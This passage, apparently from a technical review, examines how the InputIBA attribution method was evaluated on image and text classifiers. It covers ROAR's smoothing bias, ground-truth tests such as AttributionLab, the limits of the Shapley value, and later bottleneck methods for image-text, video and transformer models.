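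For Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were removed. It fell earlier for the other four methods. GradCAM and Extremal Perturbations did slightly better than IBA and InputIBA, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that the smoothness of those two methods' maps explained the difference. When they smoothed InputIBA's maps and reran the test, InputIBA matched GradCAM and Extremal Perturbations.

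This result says more about ROAR than about InputIBA. Smoothing uses only the finished map and has no access to the network, so it cannot add information about what the network does. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source:

I(F; A′ | X) ≤ I(F; A | X)

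Here X is the image, A the map, A′ the smoothed map, and F the model together with the attribution method. So a better ROAR score after smoothing cannot mean that the map has become more informative about the model.

Song and colleagues explain how this can happen using a two-pixel image whose label is the value of the first pixel. A procedure that always ranks the first pixel highest gets a perfect ROAR result, because removing that pixel destroys all information about the label. But the ranking is the same for every model, so it gives no information about any of them.

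They found the same bias on real photographs. Smoothing the attribution maps lowered accuracy after retraining, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. GradCAM, whose maps are already smooth, showed no clear gain. In another experiment, on bird photographs, they removed half of each picture without using attribution. Accuracy was 0.71 when the removed pixels were scattered and 0.28 when they formed a single rectangle, apparently because a network can use neighbouring pixels to compensate for scattered gaps but not for a solid one.

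GradCAM's small lead over InputIBA is therefore weak evidence that its maps are more faithful. The bias also casts some doubt on the poor results of Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, whose scores are scattered across the image. It counts in InputIBA's favour that it did nearly as well as the smooth methods with finer maps. However, removing pixels according to a map that follows whole objects also removes fairly solid areas. Comparing each map with an equally smooth random one would show how much of its result comes from shape alone.

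ROAR can also err in the other direction, by making a faithful map look bad. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, a network might be trained to classify pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A faithful map marks the object, so ROAR removes it, but the new network's accuracy can stay high because the position of the hole gives away the answer. A map that traces an object closely could score badly for the same reason, since removing a dog would leave a hole in the shape of a dog.

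Even without these biases, ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used. Khakzar notes that a drop in accuracy is evidence about the original network's features only if the new network and its training did not cause the drop, and calls this assumption controversial.

### Film reviews

Zhang and colleagues also tested InputIBA on text, using a four-layer LSTM trained on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. They compared it with LIME, IBA, Integrated Gradients and random scores. In a sample review praising a film's cameos, script and songs, IBA marked the text from end to end, while InputIBA, LIME and Integrated Gradients picked out relevant words.

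For Deletion and Insertion, the researchers replaced words with the marker for an unknown word. For Sensitivity-N, they masked a fixed percentage of each review, because reviews differ in length. InputIBA had the highest correlation when they masked less than half of the words, and LIME also did well. The Deletion and Insertion results were consistent with this. Integrated Gradients also performed well on these two tests but came last in every column of the ImageNet table, so a method's rank can change greatly with the kind of data.

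These results support the claim that InputIBA works beyond convolutional networks, but they come from one model and one dataset. On text, InputIBA's advantage is mainly over IBA, since LIME is a strong alternative that needs no access to the network's hidden layers. IBA's failure may be specific to the LSTM, since the hidden-layer bottleneck in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* did well on text. That method scores each word or word fragment by summing the information at its position.

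## Tests with known answers and later comparisons

Nobody knows which pixels VGG-16 uses, so the InputIBA experiments could test faithfulness only indirectly. Khakzar and co-authors later tried two ways of setting up tests where the correct attribution was known in advance. In one study they generated image patches with a chosen effect on a trained network, and in the other they set a network's weights by hand. Both studies tested all six methods that InputIBA was compared with on ImageNet, but not InputIBA itself.

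### Why synthetic images are not enough

A simpler approach is to draw images in which certain shapes determine the label, train a network on them, and compare its attribution maps with those shapes. However, the network may learn to use only some of the shapes.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a network trained on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The other had a round shape in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both correctly, even when given only the shapes near the edge. With only the central shapes, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. A faithful map would leave the centre dark, so it would score lower on a test based on the designers' intentions.

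Two training images are an extreme case, but more data would not remove the problem entirely. Khakzar points out that even if a red rectangle alone determines the label, the network may use the whole rectangle, its edges or only part of it. Khakzar still considers such datasets useful for catching gross faults, such as when a method marks every object in the picture.

### Features generated from a trained network

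In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) froze the weights of a network trained on ImageNet. They then optimised small patches of a random-noise image until the patches had the effect they wanted.

For their null-feature test they needed a patch that is irrelevant to one class, a. They optimised a first patch to raise the score for a, and a second to raise the score for another class while leaving the score for a unchanged. The second patch had to meet two conditions:

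score for a with the second patch alone = score for a with noise alone

score for a with both patches = score for a with the first patch alone

A faithful map for class a should leave the second patch dark. Two more tests used the same technique. In the class test, each patch supports a different class, so the highlighted area should move from one patch to the other when the explained class changes. In the saturation test, either patch alone produces the full score, so both should get credit.

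| Method | Null feature (lower is better) | Class test (lower is better) | Saturation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.047 | 0.039 | −0.680 |
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | −0.223 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.212 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.703 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.221 |

The null-feature column shows the score on the irrelevant patch relative to the total, averaged over 1,000 images. The class column shows the overlap between the maps for the two classes, and the saturation column shows the correlation between the two patches' scores. Khakzar and colleagues also tested plain gradients, GradCAM++ and FullGrad, which all did worse than IBA on the first two tests.

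IBA is good at leaving out irrelevant features. Its negative saturation score on a trained network confirms that it tends to pick one of two sufficient cues, as in the two-dog example. Guided Backpropagation's high saturation score is weaker evidence in its favor because the method also marks irrelevant patches.

In a variant of the class test, the image contained a single patch, and the researchers asked for a map of a class to which the patch was irrelevant. IBA and Extremal Perturbations tended to mark the patch anyway, and only GradCAM reliably marked other regions. A bottleneck map for a class that the network did not predict may therefore show the evidence for a different class.

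The study also supports InputIBA's choice of a deep layer for its first bottleneck. On a ResNet, IBA's null-feature score (lower is better) was 0.211 at the deepest of four layers and 0.315 at the earliest. Khakzar and colleagues advise using only deep layers, but the difference is modest for IBA, and the deepest layer gave the worst result of the four in the single-patch variant.

These tests establish the right answer for whole patches but not which pixels within a patch the network responds to, so they cannot check InputIBA's main claim, which concerns single pixels. The images are also unlike any photograph. A patch counts as "irrelevant" here if it has the same effect as noise, but its effect can still differ from that of a black square, so a method that measures importance against black could legitimately mark it as important.

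### A network with weights set by hand

AttributionLab avoids the uncertainty within patches by specifying the network as well as the images. In its main task, each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20), and the correct class is the colour with the most pixels.

The network detects each colour and counts its pixels. The detector uses ReLU, a standard operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For whole numbers, the expression

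G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting G(x, 5) from G(x, 4) therefore gives 1 only when x is exactly 5. Three such checks, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour. Convolutional layers then add up the matching pixels, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities.

The designers can now score each pixel's effect as +1 if it has the winning colour, −1 if it has another colour and so supports a rival class, and 0 if it is background. These equal weights are exact for the counts but only approximate for the probabilities, because after the softmax a pixel of the runner-up colour affects the winner's probability more than a pixel of a colour with a much lower count.

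Zhang and colleagues compared the maps with these values using F1, which combines precision (the share of the map's total score that lies on relevant pixels) and recall (the share of the relevant pixels' full value that the map gives them). They set the pass mark at 0.5. Recall depends on the size of the scores as well as their position. A map that marks only the relevant pixels but gives them an average score of 0.25 has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4, so it fails.

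| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| IBA, GradCAM, Extremal Perturbations | for positive contributions | not designed to show negative ones |
| DeepSHAP | if the test ignores signs | for positive or negative contributions alone |
| Integrated Gradients | with the true background as baseline | with a black baseline |
| LIME | with segments from the SAM model | with segments from the Felzenszwalb algorithm |

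Zhang and colleagues judged IBA the most faithful of the three methods in the first row. They smoothed the correct answer before scoring these three, to be fair to methods with blurry maps. The test therefore does not penalize blurriness, which InputIBA was meant to correct.

A failure shows that a method is not always faithful on networks of this type, but a pass shows much less because the method may still fail on another network.

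### Baselines and the verdict of 2021

Integrated Gradients fails or passes according to its baseline because its score for a pixel is

(pixel value − baseline value) × average gradient along the path

With the true grey as baseline, the first factor is zero for every background pixel, so the background stays dark whatever the gradients are. With black, which looks almost the same to a person, the factor is 20 in each colour channel, and the background gets random positive and negative scores.

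The true baseline also gives Integrated Gradients part of the answer, because it identifies the background in advance. A photograph has no single colour that stands for "nothing here". Khakzar notes that black is a poor choice if the object is black, and suggests using an inpainting model to predict the missing pixels from their surroundings.

The InputIBA researchers concluded from ROAR that Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP miss important features. They ran Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, which may partly explain its poor result. In AttributionLab, DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, which may be why it did poorly in ROAR. A test that removes pixels in order of signed score removes relevant pixels with negative scores last, so the method seems to have missed them.

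A second AttributionLab task strengthens the case for Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP. The network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Black is the correct baseline here, and both methods achieved nearly perfect precision and recall on almost every image. IBA ranked ninth out of eleven, ahead of only a constant map and a random one. Zhang and colleagues attribute its low precision to the blur from enlarging a hidden-layer map, and suspect that its cross-entropy loss is better suited to classification than to this task.

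The 2021 conclusion is therefore too broad. Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP did badly on those photographs with those settings, but this does not show that they miss important features in general. IBA's poor result on the counting task also supports the reason for developing InputIBA, because blur makes attributions less accurate when the correct answer consists of scattered pixels.

### How well removal tests recover the true ranking

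AttributionLab can also check the removal tests. A known weakness of these tests is the unseen-data effect, in which the output changes because the altered image is unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues simulated this effect by adding channels that respond to any colour other than the four target colours and the background, and randomly connecting them to the counting layers. The black pixels that the tests use as filler then disturb the count.

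They ranked eight methods by F1 and by each removal test, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n methods whose two ranks differ by d, the standard formula is 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)]. Applying it to the rankings printed in the appendix gives different values from the published ones:

| Test | Published, with the effect | Published, without it | From printed ranks, with the effect | From printed ranks, without it |
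|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

The published values may come from a calculation the paper does not describe, such as averaging over images. In both versions, the tests agree better with the truth when the effect is absent, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that removal tests are unreliable.

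The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two settings use different true rankings of the methods. The ranking with the effect counts only positive contributions, and the ranking without it counts both positive and negative ones. Deletion ranks the eight methods identically in both settings, so its whole improvement in the printed rankings comes from the change in the true ranking. If the second true ranking is used for both settings, Insertion's correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.76, Deletion's stays at 0.67, and Sensitivity-N's rises only from 0.40 to 0.43. According to the appendix, the second network is still susceptible to unseen colours. With only eight methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

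Against the ground truth, IBA ranked second of eight methods when only positive contributions counted, but last when negative ones counted too. The lower rank is close to its results on the removal tests, where it came seventh on Insertion, eighth on Deletion and seventh on Sensitivity-N. Some of the disagreement between the removal tests and the positive-only ranking may therefore arise because methods score better on removal tests if they separate harmful pixels from neutral ones, which IBA is not designed to do.

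This makes the 2021 InputIBA scores less certain, but doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. In AttributionLab, Integrated Gradients ranked first on Insertion and Deletion and IBA ranked near the bottom, whereas on photographs the order was reversed. The bias measured in one setting therefore can't be used to correct scores in the other. InputIBA's lead on Deletion deserves the most caution, because that test replaced removed pixels with black, as AttributionLab's did. InputIBA's Insertion test used a blurred background instead of a black one, so AttributionLab's Insertion result may not apply to it.

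The hand-built network is also a poor substitute for VGG-16. It counts colours without using shape or context, and its reaction to unseen colours is random by design, whereas a trained network's reaction depends on what it has learned. It also lacks the deep features that respond to whole objects, which InputIBA relies on, so running InputIBA on it would test the method's resolution but not its central idea.

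### What the Shapley value leaves open

Khakzar concludes in the thesis that no single evaluation is enough, because each measures something different. Removal tests measure a feature's immediate effect on the output, including effects caused by the altered image being unusual. Retraining shows whether a feature helps a network generalise, and comparison with bounding boxes shows whether a map is usable.

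One argument for trusting the Shapley value without such tests is that it is the only method that satisfies four axioms together. The axioms require that the scores add up to the output, interchangeable features get equal scores, irrelevant features get zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. The Shapley value also handles a case that simple removal gets wrong. Suppose a network recognises a Persian cat from either its ears or its whiskers. Removing only one changes nothing, so simple removal scores both at zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

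Khakzar objects that the Shapley value depends on how the features are grouped. If the left and right whiskers count as separate features and any one of the three cues is enough, each cue gets a third of the credit, so the whiskers together get two thirds instead of a half. The axioms don't determine which grouping is right. The Shapley value also needs a baseline, and calculating it exactly for N features takes 2^N runs of the network. Practical approximations can break the axioms, so they need testing as well.

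*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, without further assumptions about the data or the model, users of certain attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions, such as whether the output changes when one feature varies near its present value. The theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the change in output, and linear, as in the fourth axiom. It does not apply to InputIBA, because InputIBA's mask values are not complete in this sense, but this is not evidence that InputIBA is faithful.

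### InputIBA against a later rival

In *Diffusion Models for Attribution* (AAAI 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues tested InputIBA with its original settings for VGG-16. They found that its maps had slightly better edges than IBA's but were still somewhat blurry and assigned some attribution to the background.

Their numerical test starts from an image of pure noise and restores the original values in order of importance until the network reaches a target, such as 90% confidence. Their own method needed less than 3% of the values, while the other methods, including InputIBA, needed at least 13%. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, that is fewer than about 4,500 values, compared with at least about 19,600.

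This is a large gap, but the comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning method, and the test closely resembles what that method optimises. The method mixes noise directly into the pixels and trains a network to find a mask that keeps the prediction with as little signal as possible. It omits InputIBA's guidance from a hidden layer, which was meant to rule out masks that exploit adversarial patterns. A very small set of pixels that restores the prediction could be an excellent explanation or an adversarial pattern, and this test cannot distinguish the two.

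Chen and colleagues also try to restore the link between scores and information that InputIBA's final penalty lost. They use a theorem that the mutual information between an image and its noisy copy grows with the signal-to-noise ratio γ at a rate of half the smallest achievable error in removing the noise:

dI/dγ = ½ × minimum mean squared error

Adding up this error over the noise levels gives each pixel's score. The theorem concerns a distribution of images, but their algorithm trains the noise remover on only the image to be explained. The noise remover can then learn to reproduce that image regardless of the noise, in which case the error and every score would approach zero. InputIBA's penalty has a similar flaw, since its reference distribution also depends on the image.

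### Later methods stay in the hidden layers

Recent bottleneck methods for image-text models and video keep IBA's design without adding InputIBA's input stage. They were developed mostly to solve problems other than resolution.

Image-text models have no class label to use as a target, so M2IB, the method in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), uses the model's representation of the paired text when it explains an image, and of the paired image when it explains a text. To remove the randomness and the dependence on β, Zhu and colleagues later developed NIB, which replaces the mask in the hidden layer with one number that scales all the features together, and shrinks the noise to zero. They report average improvements over earlier methods of 9% for images and 58.83% for text, with processing about 64% faster. *Dependency,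 Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey, presents M2IB and NIB as a single line of development.

Huang and colleagues' method, TIB, addresses captions that do not match their images. A standard bottleneck has to find something in the image that fits the caption, even when nothing does. TIB estimates how reliable each image-caption pair is and requires a less close fit when the estimate is low. It still applies its mask to a hidden layer.

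The video method is closest to IBA. Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025), in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, used it to explain two detectors of deepfakes (videos manipulated with AI). They chose the layer by eye and preferred earlier layers because the maps showed more detail. InputIBA was designed to avoid this compromise, which Khakzar and colleagues' results suggest can reduce accuracy somewhat.

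Eight people marked the suspicious regions in 27 deepfakes. The region they chose most often also appeared in the explanation for 63% of the videos with one detector and 41% with the other. This moderate agreement with people is only weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

Hong and colleagues designed a bottleneck that spans several layers for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It runs from layer 4 to 12 in base-size models and from layer 8 to 24 in large ones. They extend IBA's guarantee to all of these layers, so whatever the bottleneck discards is unnecessary in each of them.

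Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, questions adding bottlenecks to already trained networks. The added noise puts a network in conditions it wasn't trained for, so it may behave differently than usual. Murphy directs this objection at IBA and the method of Hong and colleagues, but it applies equally to InputIBA, which feeds the network partly noisy images. This is the same unseen-data effect, but in the attribution method instead of the test.

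Murphy instead trains vision transformers with the bottlenecks already in place, limiting how much information the patches can exchange. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy ranged from 69.2% with no exchange to 78.2% for an ordinary transformer, and the least restricted bottleneck models came within about one percentage point of the ordinary transformer. This removes the mismatch between training and explanation, but each information limit requires training a new model, and the method cannot explain a network already in use.
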